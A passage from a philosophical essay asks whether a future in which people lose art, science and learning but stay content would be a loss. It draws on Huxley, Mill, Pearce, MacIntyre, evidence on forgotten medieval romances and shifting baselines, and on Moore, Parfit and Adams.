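Elster objects to such preferences because they are not autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this objection from one made by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Sen is concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they learn to take pleasure in very little. If we judge how well off they are by how satisfied they feel, we will underestimate their deprivation, and the better they have adjusted, the more we will underestimate it. Nussbaum develops the point in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. Both prefer to ask what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or live in good health.

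The two objections apply differently to the World State. Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he talked himself out of them, but an Epsilon has never wanted to read *Othello*, so he has no discomfort to escape from. Elster's account therefore doesn't fit him, although one can still say that other people chose his preferences for him. Sen and Nussbaum's objection doesn't depend on how an Epsilon came to be satisfied, but it applies only if reading *Othello* is among the things that people ought to be able to do, which we can't determine from his preferences.

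Another difficulty is that circumstances shape every preference. The Savage loves Shakespeare partly because he had almost nothing else to read, and people who love string quartets have usually grown up hearing them. If a preference counts for nothing when circumstances produced it, the Savage's love of *Othello* counts for no more than an Epsilon's love of the feelies. Scaling back one's desires can also be wise. A pianist who loses two fingers and takes up gardening has adapted her preferences, and it would be odd to say that her enjoyment of the garden doesn't count.

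We need a way to tell preferences with bad histories from those with harmless ones. Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want. That explains why the pianist's new preference is acceptable if she chose to develop a taste for gardening, but most tastes that seem acceptable were never planned. Another test is whether people would still endorse a preference if they knew where it came from. An Epsilon who learned about his conditioning would probably still endorse his preferences, though, because the conditioning also determines what he cares about. A third test is to give people the missing options and see whether they want them. Helmholtz laughed when he first heard *Romeo and Juliet*. Perhaps he needed more time and better teaching, but a critic could call that further conditioning.

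Because the inhabitants' preferences are adaptive, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have lost nothing. It doesn't follow that they have lost something, which depends on whether the missing things were worth having. A hedonist can accept all of this without changing her mind, since she counts pleasure rather than satisfied preferences, and an Epsilon's pleasure is real whatever caused it.

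### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill was a hedonist who thought that some pleasures are better than others in quality. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that one pleasure is more desirable than another if almost everyone who has experienced both, and is able to enjoy both, clearly prefers it for reasons other than moral obligation. Mill thought such people prefer the pleasures of the intellect, feelings and imagination, even if this leaves them somewhat discontented. He discounted the opinion of a fool who disagrees, because the fool knows only one side of the comparison.

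A hedonist who accepts Mill's test can regard the contented future as a loss if competent judges prefer the pleasures it lacks. Its people may have as much pleasure as they would have had with art and science, but of a worse kind.

Nearly everyone in the World State would choose the feelies over *Othello*, but Mill would count only the preferences of people who know both kinds of pleasure. That leaves the Savage, Helmholtz, some of the islanders and whichever Controllers have read the forbidden books. The Savage prefers *Othello*. Helmholtz is sick of writing when he has nothing to say, and he asks Mond for an island with a bad climate because he thinks he would write better there. The state exiles people who develop such tastes, so the remaining population will always seem to favour the feelies.

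Mond is a more awkward case. He could have gone to an island and continued his physics, but he joined the Controllers instead. At first sight, a competent judge has chosen contentment over truth. But Mond says that he chose to serve other people's happiness, not his own, and he calls this a duty. Mill's test excludes preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, so Mond's choice doesn't count as a vote for contentment. If anything, his regret about physics and his opinion of *Othello* put him on Mill's side. (He also gave up less than he suggests, since a Controller can read whatever he likes.)

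Mond can therefore accept Mill's ranking and still defend the World State. Mill's test can show that *Othello* gives a better pleasure than the feelies, but not that two billion people could have that pleasure without another war. A critic who uses Mill against Mond also has to challenge Mond's claims about stability.

It is also doubtful that anyone is competent in the way the test requires. A lover of Shakespeare can go to the feelies, but she knows what she is missing, so she cannot find out what it is like to enjoy them and want nothing more. Mond makes a similar point when he says that everyone lives inside a bottle. An Alpha would suffer in the narrow bottle where an Epsilon is content. Similarly, the judges' preference may be good evidence of how bad it would be for them to lose Shakespeare, but much weaker evidence of how bad it is for an Epsilon never to have read him.

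### Pearce's defence of engineered happiness

The philosopher David Pearce (2017), in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, thinks that Huxley has turned people against something they badly need. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he gives preventing suffering priority over creating pleasure, and he wants to use genetic engineering to end suffering in all sentient life. In a 2000 essay on the novel, he complains that Huxley gave his happy society features calculated to repel readers, including the shocks, the castes and the loss of love and family, and that universal happiness requires none of them.

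Even the happiness in the novel is second-rate. Pearce compares soma to a tranquilliser without a hangover. It dulls people and gives them neither insight nor more sympathy for others. Nobody seems especially happy, and people need soma partly because unpleasant feelings keep coming back. Huxley could have imagined a drug that made people kinder and more perceptive. He later came closer to doing so in *Island* (1962), his idea of a real utopia, which drew on his experiences with mescaline and LSD.

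Pearce would raise the whole range of human moods instead of fixing everyone at one pleasant level. Suppose mood now runs from −10 to +10, and genetic changes made it run from +5 to +25. A scientist whose experiment failed might drop from +20 to +8. She would still feel better than most people do today, but she could tell from the drop that something had gone wrong. Pearce calls this living on gradients of bliss. He thinks a small, naturally cheerful minority, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, already come close, and he describes them as energetic, productive and creative. He also argues that enhancing the brain's dopamine system makes people find more things rewarding, so a happier society should explore more and stagnate less.

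If Pearce is right, Mond's trade-off is false and people can have bliss, art and science together. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a cheerful minority among ordinary people, and a society made up entirely of cheerful people might behave differently. Pearce says that a related argument, based partly on studies of serotonin in rats and monkeys, is not decisive.

Pearce suggests that Greek tragedy moves us because we know what misery is like. Blissful people might find it pointless, and we might find their art vapid, but neither reaction would show whose art was better. He uses something like Mill's test against Huxley's readers, arguing that people who have never experienced a state of mind are in a poor position to condemn it, and nobody today has experienced lifelong bliss. Huxley's citizens may be happy pigs, in Mill's phrase, but Pearce thinks we are pigs too, and less happy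 than they are.

Pearce's most radical claim also covers the pure version of the contented future, in which art and science are gone. He writes that "ill-effects" from which no one ever suffers are "ontological flights of fancy". He argues that we learned what it means for things to go wrong from pain, grief and disappointment, so if these became biologically impossible, the idea would no longer apply in its ordinary sense. In his view, people who find happy dystopias disturbing are looking at them through their own unhappiness. Meanwhile, real people and animals are in pain so extreme that they would give up anything to make it stop, and it is hard to justify letting that pain continue because a world without it might produce worse art.

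Pearce also imagines us meeting a civilisation that has abolished ageing, disease and every kind of unpleasant experience. If we tried to persuade its members to bring suffering back, they would think we were mad. This is a good argument against anyone who values misery for its own sake. But someone can regret the loss of geometry without asking the contented people to suffer. They could learn geometry, and if Pearce is right that happiness and curiosity go together, they would be no less happy for it.

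Pearce's paradise is better than the contented future because its people still have art and science, and Pearce seems to agree. He describes the World State as "severely sub-optimal" and says that its inhabitants are too contented to progress to higher things. Only some of this criticism concerns the suffering that remains there. If a society can fall short because its people never reach higher things that they don't miss, then a lack isn't necessarily harmless just because nobody suffers from it. Pearce could reply that the higher things are just greater happiness, but nobody in the World State suffers from the absence of greater happiness either.

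Objective-list theorists would say that his claim about ill effects confuses two meanings of "suffer", to undergo something bad and to feel distress. If a trustee steals a child's inheritance and she never finds out, she suffers a loss, because she is poorer than she would have been, but she feels no distress. A bad effect may well have to happen to someone to be real, but it has to be felt only if nothing matters except how people feel, which objective-list theorists deny. Nagel's betrayed man was supposed to be a victim of this kind of unfelt harm.

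Pearce responds that natural selection attached our feelings to things like status and money because this helped our ancestors reproduce, and that we then mistook these things for goods in their own right. Perhaps the same is true of knowledge and art. Pain is different, he says, because it is as bad as it seems to the person in it. This gives him a good reason to be more confident that agony is bad than that ignorance is. But the fact that our curiosity evolved doesn't show that understanding is worthless, any more than the fact that pleasure evolved shows that pleasure is worthless.

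### Manipulation and free choice

Some people would object more to what the Controllers did than to the inhabitants' condition. The Controllers decided what other people would want before those people were old enough to resist, and hid the alternatives from them. In his foreword, Huxley describes the most efficient tyranny as one whose subjects "love their servitude", and he observes that propagandists have achieved more by keeping silent about the truth than by arguing against it. Replying to Pearce in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, McCormick raises a different worry about power, that only people who can afford genetic engineering will benefit from it.

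Manipulation can be wrong even when its results are good. If the Controllers used sleep-teaching to make everyone love Shakespeare, they would still be treating people as material to be shaped. Readers can therefore easily mistake their anger at the Controllers for a judgement about the loss of art. One way to separate the two is to imagine a society that loses art without anyone manipulating its people.

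Suppose that, before the treatment of 2100, every adult receives an accurate description of its effects. They have years to think about it, they can talk to people who have tried a reversible version, and nobody pressures them. Everyone accepts. (The people of the World State chose less freely, since they gave in to control after a terrible war.) On Elster's view these adults are planning their own characters, and Pearce would say that they are becoming the people they most want to be. Someone who objects only to manipulation has no objection to this, but an objective-list theorist does, because the adults have given up goods that would have made their lives better, even though they did so freely.

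The next generation did not choose the treatment, but no generation chooses its own upbringing, and parents who speak only Welsh to their children are not manipulating them. The treatment seems worse because it closes off so much, and does so permanently if the parents also destroy every record of what they gave up. Whether that wrongs their descendants depends on what they can no longer have. If the parents had permanently removed their descendants' ability to catch smallpox, nobody would complain that they had taken away an option. A critic who thinks the treatment is different has to argue that art, science and learning are worth having, which is an objection to the result and not to how it came about.

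## MacIntyre's ruined science and real forgotten losses

Parents who wanted their choice to bind every later generation would have to destroy the records of art and science thoroughly. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), a work of moral philosophy, opens with an imagined case in which some records survive. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn down laboratories and lynch physicists, and a Know-Nothing political movement takes power, stops all science teaching, and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later, enlightened people try to revive science, but they have largely forgotten what it was and have only fragments, such as torn pages from books and accounts of experiments without the theories that made them significant.

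They assemble these fragments into subjects they call physics, chemistry and biology. Adults debate relativity and evolution while knowing only scraps of either theory. Children memorise what is left of the periodic table and chant theorems of Euclid. Almost nobody realises that this isn't science. Malik (2014), in *The unravelling of morality*, calls the result a hollowed-out science, because everyone knows the vocabulary without having the knowledge behind it.

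MacIntyre's example is meant to illustrate the state of morality today. He argues that people still use moral language but have lost most of the understanding behind it. A whole civilisation could fail to notice such a loss, he would say, because even a philosopher who studied how the people in his example use the word "mass" could describe their usage accurately without discovering that anything had gone wrong. To discover that, the philosopher would need to know the word's history. Many philosophers reject MacIntyre's view of morality, but the example is useful even if that view is wrong.

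### Three kinds of ignorance

People can be ignorant of a loss in three ways. They may know that something is gone but not what it contained. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays and only seven survive complete, so scholars know many of the titles but can't read most of the plays. People may not know that anything is gone, as when a poet's work perishes and no surviving author mentions her. Or they may lack the concepts they would need to value what was lost. Someone who had never encountered the idea of a proof could find a page of Euclid and see only drawings and odd marks.

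MacIntyre's revivers don't know most of the contents of science. They know that a disaster happened, but wrongly think they have repaired the damage. They think highly of whatever the word "science" names, but they have lost the idea of testing a theory, so they can't tell an experiment from a ceremony. The contented people are ignorant in all three ways and don't even have the word. They are better placed in one respect, because they have no false version of science to satisfy them, whereas the revivers believe they already have science and so have no reason to look for it.

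Real cases can show how such ignorance arises, but they are a biased sample because historians and biologists can study only the losses that somebody eventually noticed.

### Counting lost romances

Scholars know that many medieval stories have disappeared, although they can't say what most of them contained. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated how many, using a method from ecology. An ecologist who surveys a forest always misses some species, and she has probably missed more if she saw many species only once than if she saw nearly all of them dozens of times. Kestemont and colleagues treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. They counted heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur, in six languages.

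The method, called Chao1, estimates the minimum number of missing works from the rarest surviving ones. Write *f*₁ for the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript and *f*₂ for the number that survive in exactly two. With a sample this large, the estimate is very nearly

missing works = *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

The researchers found 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts, with 326 works surviving in one manuscript and 143 in two. From these counts, they estimated that about 371 works are missing from an original total of about 1,170, so 68.3% of the works survive. Using an extension of the method, they also estimated how many more manuscripts one would have to find to see every missing work at least once. This puts the original number of manuscripts at about 40,600, of which 9.0% survive. Book historians had previously suggested about 7%, based on medieval library catalogues.

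The two rates differ so much because a work disappears only when its last copy does, so two-thirds of the stories survived the loss of nine-tenths of the manuscripts. The rates also vary by language. About 39% of the English works survive, compared with 81% of the Irish ones, whose copies scribes seem to have spread fairly evenly across works. French literature was much larger, but many of its works existed in very few copies, and only about 54% survive. Chao1 estimates a minimum number of missing works, so all these survival rates may be too high, but some of the missing manuscripts may be uncatalogued in a library.

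This is good evidence that a culture can lose hundreds of works without anyone being able to name most of them. But the method depends on surviving works. If every romance had perished, *f*₁ and *f*₂ would both be zero, and the formula would have no data to work from. The researchers also know what a romance is and why someone might want to read one, so they have the concepts that the contented people lack. If anything, the figures suggest that losing all literature by accident would be very unlikely.

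### Lost skills in Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that even without an accident, a population can gradually lose complex skills because it is too small to keep them. His example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

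Archaeological finds suggest that the Tasmanians once had some of what they later lacked. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappear. Fish bones, which had been common, vanish from sites across the island by about 3,800 years ago. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were surprised by how many fish the Europeans caught and disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

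In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and these few are the next generation's models. A larger group is likely to contain a better best copy. Let *a* measure how far a typical learner falls short of the model, *b* how widely learners' results vary, and *N* the number of learners. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

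−*a* + *b*(ln *N* + 0.577).

In an invented example, *b* is 1 and *a* is 7 for making a fishing net. Among 1,000 learners, skill rises by about 0.5 a generation, but among 300 it falls by about 0.7. If *a* is only 4 for making a simple club, the same 300 people keep getting better at it. A population that shrinks, or that the sea cuts off from its neighbours, can therefore lose its hardest skills while improving its easy ones, without anyone banning the hard ones or choosing to give them up. The model could apply to geometry as well as nets, since Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" included knowledge.

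Critics dispute both the facts and the explanation. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. He replies that this wouldn't explain why the fish bones stop while the seal bones continue. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review arguing that complexity did not decline overall, because Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes.

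Read (2012) disputes the explanation, arguing that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing in Oceania support the model, and anthropologists know of small populations with very complex technology. An experiment with paper planes also counted against the model. Planes improved over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. However, a brief experiment with a few people is weak evidence about an island's population over thousands of years. Theorists also disagree about the mathematics. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the model largely survives more cautious assumptions about how people learn. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found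 that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

The model therefore describes a possible way for a skill to disappear, and it is uncertain whether Tasmania is an example. Even if it is, the loss was far from total, because the Tasmanians kept many other skills and all the concepts that went with them. Their disgust at fish looks like an inability to value what they had lost, but it may have come first, as a taboo that ended the fishing. Archaeologists also can't tell whether stories about fishing outlived the practice.

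### Shifting baselines

Ecologists have better evidence about what people notice, because they can interview the people involved. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly proposed that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it finds at the start of its career as normal. Suppose a fish stock falls by 30% during each of three successive careers. The third scientist reports a 30% decline, although about two-thirds of the original fish have gone. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome, and researchers now apply the term to the public as well.

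Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages perceive their environment. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction. In 55 of those, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they considered a richer environment normal or perceived a greater decline. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers considered over 80% fewer seabed species depleted than the oldest did.

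This evidence has weaknesses. Soga and Gaston counted results without weighting them by size or quality, and researchers who found no effect of age may not have published. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this matters much, since nearly all the studies come from places that really have deteriorated. More seriously, every study compared young and old people at a single time rather than following a community over decades to see whether its baseline fell.

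Forgetting does not always happen, either. For *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026), da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues asked roughly 210 people in two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil whether ten medicinal plants had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with them. One community was beside a badly degraded forest and the other beside a protected one. Answers did not differ detectably by age in either place, although some older groups could name more plants than the young. The researchers suggest that older people had passed on what they knew. However, the plants also grow in local orchards, so young people still see them. Two small communities also can't establish a general rule.

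The closest case to a total loss is the baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze. A 2006 expedition found none and concluded that the species was probably extinct. Samuel Turvey, who had been on the expedition, returned two years later to interview people in fishing communities. According to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010), these communities were already in danger of forgetting an animal as conspicuous as a dolphin. Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities*, link such forgetting to a lack of communication between generations.

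If people can start to forget a dolphin within a few years, a society that stopped playing music might forget it within a few lifetimes. But the interviewers could recognize that the baiji was being forgotten because scientists still had photographs and specimens of it, and the fishers still knew what an animal was. Shifting baselines are therefore good evidence that people can fail to notice a loss, but only weak evidence that humanity as a whole could lose the concepts needed to notice one.

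### What ignorance changes

Ignorance may not make a loss worse. Suppose Ben, born into the contented future in 2290, finds a diary from 2090 that describes what music meant to its author. He learns that something has been lost, but he still has no music, and now he may be unhappy about it. If understanding the past is good in itself, he has gained a little, but this good was already part of the learning that his society lost. Ignorance matters more because of what it prevents people from doing.

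The most obvious effect is that nobody complains, though their silence, like the satisfaction of Huxley's citizens, is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

Ignorance can also reduce the demand for recovery. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* warns that people who misjudge how far nature has declined may want less of it back. Officials can make the same mistake. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how British conservation advisers set goals in 2012 for restoring the Dogger Bank, a protected part of the North Sea. They used data from the previous ten years and so ignored two centuries of decline. Meeting those goals could still have left most of the damage in place.

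People may even lose the ability to judge whether anything needs recovering. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* reports that people in New Zealand regard certain coastal nurseries for young snapper as healthy, although the nurseries contain no young snapper. Their standard of health no longer includes the fish. MacIntyre's revivers have the same problem when they judge their science by how well children recite it.

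All three effects prolong a loss but don't make it permanent. Suppose a society that knows what it has lost has a one-in-ten chance of recovering it each century, and an ignorant society has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The ignorant society would wait about 100,000 years on average, instead of 1,000. That delay would be terrible, but it would take up only a tenth of a million-year future. For ignorance alone to make the loss permanent, the chance of recovery each century would have to be far smaller than one in a thousand, or keep falling.

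Humanity has also escaped from this condition before. Early humans had no science, no memory of it and no concept of it, yet their descendants invented it. Bostrom expects that a collapsed civilisation would eventually rebuild, and says that anyone who predicts permanent collapse must explain why it would not. He mentions the destruction of some critical resource and the irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool as possible reasons, but not ignorance. Unlike early humans, the contented people have every comfort, so they would not need to experiment to relieve hunger or disease. That may make them slower to recover what was lost, but people have also looked at the stars and told stories when they had nothing practical to gain.

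### What people could find again

Recovery would restore some things and not others. Someone in the year 5000 could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, just as Euclid did. In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently worked out much the same non-Euclidean geometry. The laws of physics could also be rediscovered, because people would be testing their theories against the same world.

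If *King Lear* were lost and forgotten, nobody would write it again. The lost romances are gone too, unless a manuscript turns up. Much historical knowledge is also impossible to recover, since nobody can work out what happened once every trace of an event has disappeared. The loss of learning is therefore only partly reversible, because people could rediscover their mathematics but not most of their history.

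How much this matters depends on whether the value of art lies in particular works or in there being great works at all. People who recovered an interest in music would not compose Beethoven's quartets, but they might compose others just as good. Lovers of Beethoven might think the new quartets a poor substitute, though that may be partly because of what they grew up with. Europe lost perhaps 370 romances and went on to produce a great deal of literature. That loss is real and irreversible, but far from an existential catastrophe. So most of the value at stake probably depends on whether people ever start making art again, rather than on the survival of particular works.

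Science has another advantage over art, which is that people can more easily notice when something is missing from it. This also casts some doubt on MacIntyre's example. If his revivers tried to build a radio from their fragments of science, it wouldn't work, and an inquisitive person might begin to wonder why. People who had only very dull music would have no equally clear sign that something was missing, because the music would do everything they expected of it. They might still improve it by playing around with it, as people presumably did when they first made music.

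### Keeping the ability to recognise value

Bostrom gives a reason to protect learning that doesn't assume it has final value. He thinks we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and perhaps can't yet imagine the best futures. In his example, a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked best to them but was dismally flawed. It is therefore worth preserving, and if possible improving, people's ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it.

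This argument should appeal even to a fairly confident hedonist. Suppose she is 90% sure that only pleasure matters. If she is right, the contented future is worth 100 and a future with art and science is worth 80, because people in it spend some of their time struggling with hard problems. If she is wrong, the contented future is worth 20 and the one with art and science is worth 100. Choosing contentment immediately then has an expected value of 92, compared with 82 for choosing art and science.

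But she could also put off the choice and keep investigating. If the investigation settles the question, she can choose a future worth 100 either way, and if it fails, she can still choose contentment. If the delay loses 1 unit of value, waiting is better as long as the investigation has more than a one-in-eight chance of success. In a future that lasts millions of years, a delay of a few centuries could lose much less than 1 unit.

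The argument fails if philosophical questions of this kind have no answers, or if people have almost no chance of finding them. It also supports some kinds of learning more than others, since people need philosophy, psychology and probably some experience of art to judge what makes a life good, but it's less clear that they need to know how stars form. And the argument is only about what to choose beforehand, so if hedonism is true, people who rushed into the contented future took a foolish risk but came to no harm.

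Even so, this loss is peculiar because a society that gives up learning also loses the means of asking whether it has made a mistake. If it has, it is much less likely to find out than a society that gave up only sculpture.

### Whether our attachment is parochial

Bostrom's uncertainty also applies to us. If the contented people can be blind to music, we may be blind to goods we have never had. A creature with several more senses and a far better memory might pity us as we pity Ben, and we would not understand why. Perhaps we are attached to art and science only because we happened to grow up with them, as a contented person would be attached to card games.

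One version of this objection is that we don't consider ourselves the victims of a catastrophe, so we shouldn't consider the contented people victims either. But we can accept that we are missing a great deal. Our ignorance of higher goods would then be bad for the same reason that theirs is, and it would be a catastrophe if we could never overcome it. Bostrom similarly suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. The main difference between us and the contented people is that we can still look for goods we don't have, and someone worried about what we are missing has an extra reason to want us to keep looking.

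A more troubling version is that our preference for art and science is only a bias. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for status quo bias in their 2006 paper *The Reversal Test*. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, such as human intelligence. She must then explain why the present amount happens to be about the best. If she can't, she is probably biased.

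Most people who would regret losing art and science pass this test. They think less understanding would be worse, and they would welcome more. Many would also be delighted by a new sense that made a new art possible, so they aren't attached only to the kinds of art that already exist. Someone who was horrified by the loss of music but had no interest in gaining anything comparable would find their reaction harder to justify.

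We can also adapt Bostrom and Ord's double version of the test. Imagine that a pollutant is about to dull everyone's ability to enjoy music, and that people take a permanent treatment that exactly compensates for it. Years later the pollutant disappears, leaving them able to enjoy music more richly than anyone can today. Few would want a drug that returned them to the old level. That suggests that people value enjoying music, and not just keeping the amount of enjoyment they were used to.

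These tests prove less than they might seem to. Failing them isn't proof of bias, because there can be good reasons to think the present amount of something is about right, such as the risk of changing it. They also require a single quantity that can go up or down, and "art, science and learning" is not obviously one. Most importantly, they detect a bias towards the present amount of a thing, whereas the charge of parochialism is about which things we value at all. A contented person who thought that fewer card games would be worse and more would be better would also pass.

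To show that geometry is more than our version of card games, we have to compare the two, and we have an advantage because many of us have tried both. The competent judges in the previous section had a similar advantage and similar problems. A good future need not contain string quartets, and if our descendants gave them up for something better that we can't imagine, we would have no reason to call it a catastrophe. But Ben's people gave up art and science and got nothing better in return. To regret their future, we only need to think that art and science were worth having, not that they are the best things there could be.

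## Moore's unseen world and Adams's shared project

Even if art and science were worth having, it is hard to say whom their loss would be bad for. Ben would not have existed in a history that kept them, so the loss doesn't make him worse off. If the loss is still bad, it may be bad without being bad for anyone then alive. *Hedonism*, a chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), gives the best-known argument for this kind of value.

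### Two worlds that nobody sees

Moore asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thinks it is better that the beautiful world should exist, and that it would be our duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable. He admits that nobody will ever face this choice, but he is arguing against a universal claim, so a single imaginable case is enough.

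The claim comes from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Sidgwick knew that artists may work without thinking of an audience, and that people may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who ends up with it. But he thought that when we reflect calmly, we can justify the importance of such things only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings.

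He also appealed to common sense. He thought people value art and knowledge roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. People most admire science that has proved useful. They respect apparently useless research because it may turn out to be useful and because curiosity is an innocent pleasure. In the dispute over vivisection in his day, both sides argued mainly about its harms and benefits.

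This is reasonable evidence about why people support science, but it can't show that understanding has no value of its own, because understanding and its benefits usually occur together. In the contented future, people would have the benefits without the understanding, since machines would supply the practical ones and cards would give as much pleasure as curiosity would have. On Sidgwick's view, that future would lack nothing of value.

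Moore's thought experiment also has a weakness. Moore asks us to imagine two worlds that no one observes, but we can hardly imagine them without seeing them in our minds. A reader who pictures the heap of filth may feel disgusted and mistake the disgust for a judgement about the heap.

Moore came to put less weight on unseen beauty. By the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* he thinks its value is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912) he suggests that nothing is intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness, so an unseen world would have no intrinsic value.

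Moore did not conclude that only pleasure matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that contemporaries such as Hastings Rashdall and Franz Brentano held similar views about what is good. A central part of Moore's version is the organic whole, whose value can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. To take invented numbers, an unseen painting might be worth 0 and a moment of idle pleasure 1, while enjoying the painting's beauty is worth 50. Sidgwick finds knowledge worthless when he considers it apart from the accompanying consciousness, and infers that only the consciousness was good, but this doesn't follow if Moore is right about wholes.

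Moore makes a similar argument about pleasure, using Plato's *Philebus*. Socrates describes a life full of the greatest pleasures but without memory, knowledge or true opinion, so whoever lived it would not know they were enjoying themselves. He calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus, who had said that pleasure was all he needed, has no answer. But the contented people remember last night's card game and know they are happy, so even if the argument refutes hedonism, it doesn't show that they lack anything important.

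### The sealed library

Suppose the adults who took the treatment of 2100 had sealed every score, novel and proof in a vault under a mountain instead of destroying them. Everything in the vault survives for a million years, but nobody ever opens it or knows it is there. Is this future any better than one in which the vault burned in 2101?

Even on his 1903 view, Moore would struggle to say that the vault makes the world much better. A musical score is mostly ink on paper, and a shelf of Beethoven's scores looks no more beautiful than a shelf of random notes. The proofs aren't knowledge, since, as Sidgwick says, knowledge can exist only in minds. On Moore's later view, the vault adds nothing, which seems right if it is certain to stay shut.

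In practice, nobody could be certain of that. Even if the chance of someone finding and opening the vault were only one in ten thousand each century, there would be about a 63% chance of it being opened within a million years. Anyone who hopes that people will one day read again therefore has a strong reason to preserve the library. But this reason concerns the library's instrumental value, so it disappears if we stipulate that nobody will ever read the books.

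So if the loss of art and science is bad in itself, it is bad because people no longer play music, read books or prove theorems. If people left an intact library unopened for a million years, they would lose as much as if it had burned.

### When people take part

A less extreme view than Moore's is that art and science have impersonal value, but only when people take part in them. On this view, if Clara had lived instead of Ben, her cello playing would have made the world better by more than it benefited her.

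To test this, suppose that Ben is so contented that his welfare equals Clara's. Someone who preferred Clara's world only because she was better off should now be indifferent, while someone who thinks that art has impersonal value should still prefer it. Knutzen (2023) applies this test to science in *Unfinished Business*. Even if progress made future people no better off, Knutzen thinks it would obviously still be meaningful for them to find a unified theory of physical forces or learn how common intelligent life is.

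Many people would agree, but when welfare is equal, they can prefer the world with science without giving up any welfare, so their agreement doesn't show that they value science much. Knutzen also describes a choice between a long future with little cultural achievement and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so choosing the shorter future means giving up some total welfare. If it makes sense to hesitate between them, cultural achievement has some value apart from welfare, though a person could also hesitate because they doubt that a larger total of welfare is better.

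In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes people who would give such achievements great weight. At the end of the book, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If those billion years were a day, 5,000 years would last less than half a second.

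Parfit says two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of a vast amount of happiness. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas are still to come.

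A utilitarian could think the contented future excellent if its people were numerous and happy enough, but someone who cared mainly about the ideal goods would think it almost as bad as extinction. Such a person might be glad that the contented people treated one another justly, but the contented people would make no progress in understanding what justice requires. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was the least advanced of the arts and sciences, because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, and that it might therefore have the most progress ahead of it.

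These pages describe the second group without arguing that it is right. The group agrees with utilitarians that extinction would be so bad, but for different reasons, so this agreement doesn't support its view of the contented future either.

### Keeping faith with earlier people

The loss could also be bad because it ends a project that earlier people began. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubts that we can rank whole futures containing entirely different people as better or worse. He would rather base our concern for later generations on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or network of projects, that people generally share. This project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, the development of artistic traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children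 and grandchildren.

Adams thinks quality of life is too abstract to capture these concerns, because it emphasizes how good things are at particular moments over how they came about. People care about the shape of their lives and not only about how pleasant each day is, and the shape of human history can matter in the same way. He thinks we owe this project some loyalty, and that even beings from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. The contented future could be pleasant on every day of its million years and still be a poor continuation of what came before.

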